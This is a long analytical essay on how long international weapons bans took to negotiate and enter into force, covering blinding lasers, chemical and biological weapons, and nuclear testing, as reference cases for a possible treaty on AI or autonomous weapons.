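The ban came before the weapon spread, though supporters sometimes go further and say that nobody had ever used one. In the early 1980s, British warships carried a laser sight meant to dazzle. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported the Red Cross's account of an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991. US military intelligence thought that lasers had probably injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war. Some of these injuries may have come from rangefinders.

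Rebecca Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated the ban and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Mines Action Canada credits the protocol with stopping the American and Chinese programmes. But the Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser eight days before states adopted the protocol, so the treaty cannot have caused that cancellation. The negotiations probably contributed, since the Pentagon's spokesman said Perry wanted to lead the effort in Vienna to stop the weapon from proliferating.

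The argument therefore depends mostly on the last premise, that other weapons are similar enough.

### Crootof's objection

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, accepts that the ban worked but argues that the reasons it worked don't apply to autonomous weapons. She compares both weapons with a list of traits that successful bans tend to share, and finds that only one, pressure from campaign groups, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

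She argues that blinding lasers offered armies little they could not get in other ways. A dazzler can often stop an enemy soldier just as well, and American forces used dazzlers in Iraq. Autonomous weapons can do things no substitute can, such as reacting faster than a person or operating where a person would die.

The evidence from 1995 supports her on this point, including that from campaigners. Human Rights Watch concluded that year, after many interviews with people in the American programmes, that the lasers had very limited military use. That was a good argument for the ban, but it also makes the ban a weaker guide to bans on weapons that armies value.

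Crootof also argues that states knew exactly which capability they were giving up when they banned blinding lasers, whereas in 2015 they could not agree on what separated a "fully" autonomous weapon from systems already in service. She adds that because some autonomous weapons were already in use, a ban on them would not be preventive in the way the laser ban was.

Banned and permitted lasers were hard to tell apart. A rangefinder and a blinding weapon can have similar technical specifications, and delegates spent much of their time on what "specifically designed" meant. They settled on a distinction based on the weapon's purpose. Drafters of an AI rule might also find a workable distinction after enough negotiation. But a rule based on a weapon's purpose is easy to evade, and the laser ban has not been tested by a major army that badly wanted to evade it.

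### The campaigners' case

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, published about two weeks before Crootof's article, addressed some of these differences. It conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was therefore more urgent. Crootof replied that the paper had not considered how the same difference would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. The effect on willingness matters most to a forecaster.

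Human Rights Watch argues more convincingly against the fear that a ban would stifle useful technology. Governments had the same worry about lasers, but after the 1995 protocol they kept developing laser-guided bombs, and surgeons used lasers to correct eyesight. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly spare self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones. But it would have to prohibit the weapons that armies find most useful, which the laser protocol did not.

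Campaigners also argue that military powers have a selfish reason to accept a ban. Experts at the Red Cross meeting in 1991 expected rich countries to have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. After that, their own soldiers would be targets. The US Marine Corps shared this concern, because marines who looked through binoculars or laser designators risked being blinded. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. It could apply to AI wherever a leading state expects its rivals to catch up soon, though in 1995 the Pentagon could act on it without giving up much.

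American and British military concerns shaped Articles 1 and 2, and the United States dropped its opposition only after deciding that it had no military need to blind people. This drafting history contradicts Mines Action Canada's bolder claim that delegates put military considerations aside because the human cost was so great.

The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons began in May 2014. They have already lasted three years longer than it took to get from the Swedish and Swiss draft to a finished laser ban.

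## Which rule is being timed: chemical and biological weapons

Governments eventually wanted stronger rules for poison gas and germ weapons than the laser protocol's limits on use and transfer, and how long each rule took depended on its strength. A ban on use, which applies only in war, came less than seven years after the First World War. A ban on possession, which also forbids states to make or keep the weapon, took just over three years for germ weapons. A verified ban, which adds inspectors to check that states comply, took 24 years for chemical weapons and still does not exist for germ weapons.

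### Banning use, 1899 to 1925

Governments first outlawed gas before any army had fought with it. In 1899 delegates from 26 states met in The Hague to limit armaments. They failed to do so, but they wrote down the customs of war and issued three declarations about new weapons. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a country outside the declaration joined the fighting.

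The United States refused to sign the declaration. Its naval delegate argued that gas was untested and might decide a future war without causing needless suffering, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a history that draws on the League of Nations archives. Britain then refused too, because the declaration lacked consensus without the Americans.

In 1915 German troops outside Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, and it drifted over the Allied trenches. The 1899 Hague declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles, so the attack fell outside its wording. The loophole probably made little difference, since both sides were soon firing gas shells.

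After the war, public disgust with gas did not produce a quick treaty. The former belligerents kept their chemical programmes and felt no hurry. The League of Nations resisted the subject because it existed to end war, and new rules for fighting seemed to concede that wars would go on. The first real progress came outside the League, at a naval conference the United States convened in Washington at the end of 1921. A committee there concluded that nobody could regulate the production of poison gas, because most of the compounds had ordinary industrial uses, and proposed legalising gas against military targets. The American delegation blocked this, and in February 1922 the five naval powers signed a treaty banning the use of gas altogether. The treaty never took effect, because France disliked its rules on submarines and would not ratify it.

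Three years later, 44 delegations met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade. The United States proposed adding chemical weapons to the list of controlled exports, and Poland proposed adding germ weapons. The delegates could not separate military chemicals from industrial ones, because they were the same chemicals. Countries without a chemical industry objected that export controls would leave them unable to retaliate, while industrial countries could still make their own gas.

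The delegates gave up on trade controls, took the gas article from the Washington treaty and made it a separate one-page protocol. Poland insisted on including "bacteriological methods of warfare". Epidemics had killed hundreds of thousands of people there during and after the war, and there were rumours of a germ weapons programme in Soviet Russia, which was not at the conference. No delegation objected, and the conference adopted the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925.

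The protocol bans only the use of chemical and biological weapons, so under it states may still develop, make and stockpile them. It also works as a contract among its members, so it does not protect a country that hasn't joined, and a member that suffers a gas attack may reply in kind. Many governments stated that right when they ratified. In practice, the protocol forbade members to use gas against each other first.

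The Geneva Protocol entered into force in February 1928 without the United States, which had started the discussion. The Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline* records that President Truman withdrew the protocol from the Senate in 1947 and that the United States ratified it in April 1975. If the United States counts as one of the two leading powers of the 1920s, the ban on use did not meet the leading-power test for fifty years.

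### Splitting germs from gas

For four decades nobody extended the ban to possession. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan for general disarmament that would have eliminated chemical and biological weapons along with nearly all others, but neither plan was adopted.

The sustained effort began in August 1968 at the disarmament committee in Geneva, now the Conference on Disarmament. On 6 August, Britain submitted a paper proposing a separate treaty on biological warfare. Governments could therefore take up biological weapons without first settling what to do about chemical ones, which the committee put on its agenda on 15 August.

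Britain followed with a draft treaty on 10 July 1969. The minister responsible, Fred Mulley, told Parliament that it would ban the use, production and possession of biological agents (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). The draft did not provide for inspecting laboratories or factories. When a member of Parliament asked about this in November, the answer was that inspections would have to be so intrusive that many states would refuse them, and that they would give "no guarantee against clandestine production" (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, 1969).

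Eight days after that answer, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and he asked for nothing in return. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* covered both lethal and incapacitating agents. It confined American work to defensive research, called for the Secretary of Defense to plan the disposal of existing stocks, and associated the United States with the principles of the British draft. Nixon had ordered a review of the programmes soon after taking office, the first in more than fifteen years, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969).

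The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. The day before Nixon's announcement, it and eight allies submitted a resolution to the UN General Assembly that treated the two together. In the spring of 1971 they gave way and proposed a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. The committee had a finished text by the autumn.

Britain was not entirely pleased with the result and refused to sponsor the draft, according to a *Financial Times* article from August 1971 included in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, a catalogue of documents and press reports. The British proposal had banned use as well as possession, but the final treaty left use to the 1925 protocol. Governments that had wanted a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon did get a commitment from its members to go on negotiating about chemical weapons, according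 to OPCW (2020), a history from the organisation that now carries out the chemical ban.

The General Assembly endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971, three years and four months after the British paper. States began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975. It needed American ratification to enter into force, and the Senate did not approve it during Nixon's first term.

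### The Soviet programme

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Otherwise, the treaty depends on states keeping their word and sharing information voluntarily, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements to draw lessons for AI.

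The Biological Weapons Convention passes the leading-power test on paper, since the United States and the Soviet Union both ratified it. But the Soviet Union broke the treaty by secretly continuing to develop biological weapons. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, which nothing set up under the treaty had detected.

### Twenty-four years to a verified ban on gas

Estimates of how long the chemical weapons talks took range from 12 to 24 years, depending on the starting date. UNODA gives 12 years, counting from the formal working group of March 1980. Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, gives about 20, counting from the signing of the biological treaty in 1972. *Chemical weapons*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, gives 24, counting from the agenda item of August 1968. Dorn (1994), who watched some of the talks, says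 in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that they took almost a quarter of a century.

For chemical weapons, 1968 is the right start for the campaign clock, although the case for it is weaker than for biological weapons. Little happened in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to work out a joint proposal, but the committee did not set up its working group until 1980. The push was at least continuous, because the subject stayed on the agenda and members of the biological treaty had a legal duty to pursue it.

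The main obstacle was checking compliance. According to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law (2011), governments needed a system that was effective without being too intrusive. The United States wanted international inspectors at weapons stores, production plants and destruction sites. In August 1983 it invited delegations to a facility in Utah to see how inspectors could verify destruction. The Soviet Union and all its allies except Romania declined. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a full American draft. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but negotiators eventually used it as the basis of their text.

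The deadlock broke on 6 August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister accepted short-notice inspections that states would have no right to refuse. He invited the delegates to a Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikany, which they visited that October.

Histories of the talks usually give three reasons for their later success. One is the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988, in which Iraq used gas on a large scale. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* says this use sped up the talks towards the end of the decade. Both countries belonged to the 1925 protocol, so the war was also evidence that a ban on use was not enough.

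The end of the Cold War also helped "in part", according to Walker, who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985. The thaw before it seems to have mattered more, because the Soviet Union made its concession on inspections two years before the Berlin Wall fell. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002. In May 1991 Bush promised to destroy every American chemical weapon within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, and gave up the right to retaliate with gas.

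The remaining reason was industry support. The United Nations (2022) lists industry among the groups that spent years advocating the treaty. Chemical companies could have been powerful opponents, because they would have to admit foreign inspectors to their plants. Trial inspections had dealt with some of the practical worries. In February 1989 the United States ran one at a private American chemical plant, to find procedures that would satisfy security needs without much disrupting the business. The Soviet Union and others then tried the same at their own plants.

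It isn't possible to say exactly how much each contributed, because they overlapped. The Soviet change of mind seems most likely to have been decisive, because a treaty with compulsory inspections was out of reach until then. The war had been going on for almost seven years by that point, and the talks took five more. The final push came in 1992 from two compromise drafts, one from Australia in March and one from the German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, in June. The Conference on Disarmament adopted the text on 3 September 1992, and 130 countries signed it in Paris the following January.

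The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Walker recalls that while the treaty awaited the 65 ratifications it needed, a preparatory commission spent four years finishing tasks the negotiators had left over and building the new inspection body, a stage that a ban without inspectors does not need.

### How the inspections work

The inspection body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, which has 193 member states. It uses a definition that avoids the problem of 1925, under which any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry. The ban therefore also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The treaty's three lists of chemicals only determine how closely inspectors monitor them, so an unlisted chemical can still be illegal as a weapon.

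Each member starts by declaring its weapons, its weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle relevant chemicals. OPCW inspectors then visit the declared sites. They check that states are destroying their stocks and routinely inspect commercial plants, using different procedures for each list of chemicals and for other chemical factories.

If a member suspects that another is hiding something, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors arrive at short notice at the place the accuser has named, and the accused state cannot turn them away, though it may shield equipment or documents that have nothing to do with the treaty. Allegations that someone has used chemical weapons follow a separate procedure, in which investigators collect samples and a network of approved laboratories analyses them.

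None of this has ended chemical warfare. Syria used chemical weapons against its own population while it was a member of the OPCW, and Russia used a nerve agent to try to kill a former spy. But OPCW investigators publicly identified the Syrian government as responsible, and the other members suspended some of its rights. No international body made a comparable finding about the Soviet germ programme while it was running.

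### The same weapons, timed three ways

| Rule | Clock starts at | Time to adoption | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on use** (gas and germs) | End of the First World War, November 1918 | 6 years 7 months | 9 years 3 months |
| | Washington conference, late 1921 | about 3½ years | about 6 years |
| **Ban on possession, no inspections** (germs) | British paper, August 1968 | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 7 months |
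| **Verified ban** (gas) | Agenda item, August 1968 | 24 years | 28 years 8 months |
| | Working group, March 1980 | 12½ years | 17 years |
| **Verified ban** (germs) | Talks on verification, 1991 | none after 35 years | none |

Counting from November 1918, it took under seven years to get a treaty banning the use of poison gas and almost 74 to get a verified ban. For gas, no other choice about how to measure the time matters as much as which ban is counted, except starting from the Hague declaration, which lengthens the count for the verified ban to 93 years.

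The ban on use is the hardest to time. The end of the war is a convenient starting date, but no government was pressing for a treaty then, so the 6 years 7 months counted from it is probably too long. The Washington conference is also an imperfect starting date, because it began as talks about navies. The true figure lies somewhere between the two rows of the table.

### Adding inspections to the germ treaty

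Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began trying to add inspections in 1991, when the chemical treaty was nearly finished and looked like a model. A group of experts studied possible methods from 1992 to 1994. A special conference in 1994 set up a second group, which had to write a binding protocol before the review conference due in late 2001.

According to *Brief introduction and report*, a British parliamentary document from the period, that protocol was to work much like the chemical treaty. States would have had to declare their biological sites and activities and accept visits, and serious suspicions would have led to a challenge investigation. In 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, partly because it feared its companies would lose commercial secrets, and the talks stopped after ten years of work without producing a rule.

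The deadlock lasted 21 years, until the 2022 review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. The conference's president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, said that no topic would be excluded, including verification and legally binding measures (Dando and Whitby, 2025). The group covers seven subjects, from scientific advice to help for states under attack, and decides everything by consensus.

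The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, writes in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report by late August. But under the usual diplomatic procedure, no state has to stand by any paragraph until the whole text is agreed, and the open parts include the subjects the chairman had set aside as too divisive, such as the role of consensus in any new bodies.

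Verification has made less progress than the percentage implies. In August delegates were negotiating what a further working group would discuss about verification, and whether anything it produced could be legally binding, rather than negotiating inspections themselves. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), while Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions. States also have a long-running disagreement about exports. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales.

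Even if delegates settle everything in December, they will only have recommendations for the 2027 review conference. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing reports that AI had designed viruses not seen in nature, and argued that rules were falling behind. He also warned that the 2027 conference may need to put some decisions into effect at once, because the next one is not until 2032. Bencini warned that if the talks fail, "the whole process risks imploding" and members will be back where they were in 2021. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would be better, and Guthrie thinks the 1925 protocol is the obvious candidate.

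### Did weak enforcement buy speed?

Governments may have agreed on the germ treaty quickly because they left out inspections. The comparison with gas is unusually good evidence for this. Largely the same governments took up both subjects in the same committee in the same month, and they finished the germ treaty almost 21 years before the gas treaty.

In the spring of 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a quick ban on gas as well, through a chemical treaty modelled on the biological one, without international inspectors. The United States and Britain turned it down, choosing to wait for a treaty with inspections. Press reports in the CBW Events catalogue describe Soviet complaints that the two were stalling.

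They may have had another motive, though. The governments that owned gas thought it had more military value than germs. Nixon gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty and without asking the Soviet Union to do the same, yet the United States kept the option of retaliating with gas until 1991. A government that wants to keep a weapon has good reason to insist on strict inspections that its rival will refuse. Some of the 21 years should therefore be attributed to the military value of gas, though the record doesn't show how many.

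The British government's 1969 answer is a more serious challenge to the claim. If many states would not accept inspections, and inspections could not have detected cheating, then the drafters gave up nothing by leaving them out, because the alternative to a weak treaty was no treaty.

Britain was right about what states would accept. The Soviet Union would not attend a workshop on inspections in 1983, and did not accept the principle of inspections for chemical weapons until 1987. Holding out for inspections in 1969 would have meant waiting at least 18 years. Even that wait probably would not have been enough, since the United States refused inspections for biological weapons in 2001, when the Cold War was long over and chemical weapons inspectors were already at work.

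Whether inspections could have worked is less clear. Germs multiply, so a state that keeps a small sample can grow a large quantity later, and the equipment for growing them also makes vaccines. Inspectors could never have guaranteed that a country had no secret programme, but chemical inspectors can't guarantee that either, as Syria showed. Inspections are more usefully compared with having no inspectors at all. The treaty had none, and the Soviet programme was not exposed under it until defectors talked. Short-notice visits would at least have made the programme riskier to run.

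So negotiators gave up strong enforcement of the germ ban for speed only in a limited sense, because no stronger rule was available in 1969. The drawback came later, when anyone who wanted inspections had to persuade every member to add them to an existing ban, and 35 years have not been enough. However, Guthrie points out that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared, and gives the convention a major share of the credit. That is hard to prove, but a world with no germ treaty until the 1990s could easily have been worse.

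Wasil and colleagues concluded that an international agreement on AI would probably need effective verification. If they are right, the 24 years for the chemical weapons treaty are a better guide to AI than the three for the biological weapons treaty, and the unfinished talks on biological weapons inspections belong in the reference class too.

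## When a treaty counts as binding: nuclear testing

A dispute over inspections also delayed the ban on nuclear testing and led to two separate treaties. The first, finished in July 1963, banned every test except those underground and became law eleven weeks later. The second, finished in September 1996, banned all tests but has not become law. Even so, only three countries are known to have tested a nuclear weapon since then. How long the campaign for a full ban took therefore depends on whether a forecaster counts a treaty as binding when it becomes law or when most countries follow it.

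### Fallout and a three-year pause

At the end of February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew died. In April Nehru called for a standstill on tests. According to the encyclopedia article *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, he "spoke for many".

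The American agency that ran the tests denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents, cites a much later government study that tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. Protest grew in many countries, and Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called for a ban.

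For several years, each superpower mostly made offers it expected the other to refuse. In May 1954, President Eisenhower told his advisers that accepting a pause in testing could put the Russians "on the spot". According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, the Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955 as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base. Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, but only if it came with inspections and an end to producing bomb material.

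The Soviet Union changed the politics of a test ban in March 1958 by announcing that it would stop testing. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask scientists from both sides whether cheating on a ban could be detected. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the open air down to one kiloton (the Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

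The day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all carried out a few last tests before talks opened on 31 October. They then paused testing for almost three years without a treaty. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union started testing again, and the United States followed within weeks. The four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record.

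### How many inspections

Other countries can detect a test in the open air because its radioactive debris drifts across borders. They detect an underground test mainly by the tremor it causes, and the tremor from a small test can look like an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

The Soviet Union accepted the principle in June 1957 but would not name a number, according to a chronology in Time. At Geneva it wanted a veto over each visit, and posts staffed mainly by the host country. It later dropped its demand for a veto, but by then new American data seemed to show that the scientists had underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. The data turned out to be wrong, but in the meantime they helped opponents of a ban, who thought up elaborate ways to cheat. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary,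 recalled a claim that the Soviets might test behind the moon.

The two sides still came close to a treaty. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to ban all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which they would pause. They had only the length of the pause and the number of inspections left to settle at a summit in Paris that May. But on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the two sides lost their chance at an agreement.

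The Kennedy administration first asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors. The Soviet Union usually offered three, and in late 1961 it withdrew that offer. By the end of 1962 Khrushchev was again hinting at two or three. American officials thought eight to ten would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

The superpowers' stated positions differed by only two inspections a year. But the two sides had not agreed how inspectors would work, and they distrusted each other's motives. Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society, which is more or less what Khrushchev feared. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

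In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, raised a separate objection, arguing that the United States could stay ahead only by testing in every environment. If they had testified against a full ban, the Senate would have rejected it. So settling the dispute over numbers would probably not have produced a full ban.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

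In October 1962 the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and afterwards both wanted to ease tensions. Kennedy also wanted a test ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. He told reporters in March 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

In June Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow, in a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. When the talks began on 15 July, he refused to allow even one inspection and dismissed American assurances. The delegations turned to the narrower ban and finished the treaty on 25 July. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

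Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It also helped Kennedy win over the Joint Chiefs, who supported the treaty in return for an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Most of the public protest had been about fallout, so the narrower ban still met the main complaint.

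The United States had already raised a ban of this kind in 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed one limited to the atmosphere in September 1961. The final talks were short because the Soviet Union had decided to accept an offer that had been open for about four years.

After the compromise largely ended fallout, public pressure for a full ban faded, and the superpowers tested underground for almost three more decades. According to the Nuclear Museum, the State Department concedes that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development. France and China did not join and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980, respectively. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, which Kennedy had hoped to prevent.

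This resembles the germ weapons treaty, which negotiators finished quickly by leaving out inspections and then could not strengthen. The partial test ban is the clearer example of an early success reducing the pressure for more, because the people who had marched against fallout had mostly got what they wanted. Still, if Kennedy had held out for a full ban in 1963, the result would probably have been more tests in the open air, since Khrushchev would accept no inspections and the Joint Chiefs would accept no full ban.

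### The slow treaties of 1974 and 1996

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. It stalled in the Senate into the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recounts on the blog Arms Control Wonk. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and in 1990 the two agreed on new rules for checking compliance. The treaty entered into force that December, more than sixteen years after the signing, though both governments had said in 1976 that they would keep to the limit in the meantime.

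Talks on a full test ban opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The negotiators got a deadline in 1995, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, agreed to extend it indefinitely. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, note that the bargain included a promise to finish the test ban by 1996.

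The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids any nuclear explosion, however small. It also created a network of monitoring stations and allowed for on-site inspections, which the superpowers had disagreed about in 1963. A member can request an inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council agree. No member can veto an inspection, and there is no annual limit on them.

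India blocked the test-ban treaty in Geneva in August 1996, where the conference could adopt it only by consensus. India objected that the treaty set no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm, and it also opposed the conditions for entry into force. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did with theirs in 2013. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, according to IPPNW's Peace and Health Blog (2026). President Clinton, who called the treaty "the longest-sought, hardest-fought prize in arms control history", signed it two weeks later.

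### Forty-four states with a veto

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states named in it have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted this condition, because they did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan or Israel stayed free to test.

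The clause gave each of the 44 states a veto over the treaty's entry into force. After the General Assembly vote, India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but it has blocked the treaty at this later stage by never signing.

Nine of the 44 are still missing:

- **Never signed:** India, North Korea and Pakistan.
- **Signed but never ratified:** China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States.
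- **Ratified, then withdrew the ratification:** Russia.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Ratification needed two-thirds of the senators present. Republican opponents argued that the treaty would make American weapons harder to modernise and that rivals could cheat without being caught, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never brought it to a vote, because Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010 and he focused on a separate treaty, with Russia.

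Russia ratified in 2000. Its parliament voted to withdraw the ratification in October 2023, and President Putin signed the law in November. Officials said they wanted parity with the United States, which had signed but not ratified. Russia remains a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. The number of required ratifications still missing rose from eight to nine, 27 years after the treaty was finished.

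The test ban's entry-into-force clause may not explain the whole delay, but other treaties set an easier condition. The chemical weapons ban needed 65 ratifications from any states. The test ban has 179, the latest from Tonga in July 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), the body preparing to run the treaty. It would have become law long ago under the chemical weapons rule.

But that treaty would not have bound the United States, China, India, Pakistan or North Korea, since no clause can make a state ratify. An easier condition would have brought the treaty into force sooner, but the treaty still would not have passed the leading-power test. Its members would also have had a working inspection system, but they could not have used it in a state that had not joined.

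### Threats to resume testing in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. On 29 October President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, but within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he did not. Putin told his military to prepare options for testing, and China said it would keep to its moratorium.

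The annual UN resolution supporting the treaty passed by 168 votes to one, with three abstentions. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, reports that the United States cast the only vote against, its first against the resolution. It explained that it "is not currently pursuing" ratification. Russia and China voted in favour.

In February 2026 the State Department's Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly exploding a nuclear device on 22 June 2020, near its old test site at Lop Nur. China had allegedly muffled the blast by setting it off inside a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that looked like a single explosion. China called the charge "outright lies".

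The CTBTO said on 17 February that its stations had recorded two very small tremors at that moment, twelve seconds apart. Rusten places them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and these events were far smaller. The CTBTO said it could not determine their cause from this data alone.

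An inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The United States also made its accusation more than five years after the alleged test, which would make evidence on the ground harder to find.

Diplomats spent the rest of the year defending the moratorium. At the NPT's review conference in May, delegates kept support for the test ban in the draft outcome over American objections but never adopted the draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*. In September Russian officials blamed Washington for keeping the treaty out of force, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported. On 30 September the United States set off a large conventional explosion in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests, according to the agency that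 maintains the American nuclear arsenal (NNSA, 2026).

By late September, eleven months after Trump's order, the United States had still not carried out a nuclear test.

### Three places to stop the clock

Nehru's call is the best starting point for dating the campaign. It was only one speech, but protests, Soviet proposals and then formal talks followed it without a long break until 1963.

| Rule | Nehru's call to finished text | To entry into force | To acceptance by both leading powers |
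|---|---|---|---|
| Partial ban (1963) | 9 years 4 months | 9½ years | 9½ years |
| 150-kiloton limit (1974) | 20 years 3 months | 36 years 8 months | 36 years 8 months |
| Full ban (1996) | 42 years 5 months | none after 72 years | none after 72 years |

For the full ban, the choice of which date counts as binding matters more than anything else. It hardly matters for the partial ban, because that treaty needed only three ratifications, all from the governments that had written it, including the two leading powers.

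The 42 years should count as one effort, as the gas talks do, because the partial ban's preamble committed its members to keep seeking an end to all tests. Pressure did fade after 1963, and a forecaster could treat the work of the 1990s as a new campaign. The text took just two years and eight months from the opening of talks in 1994. Cluster munitions are counted that way, but governments had dropped that issue for a quarter of a century.

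A fourth possible endpoint is when testing stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990. The United States last tested in 1992, about 38 years after Nehru's call and four years before the treaty's text was finished.

### A success without legal force

In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, argues that the full ban is one of the most successful agreements of the nuclear age. His evidence is that countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, while today 188 states have signed it and none is openly violating it. Since 1996, the only countries known to have tested are India and Pakistan, both in 1998, and North Korea, six times up to 2017. The monitoring system has more than 300 stations, detected all six North Korean tests, and works better than the negotiators expected.

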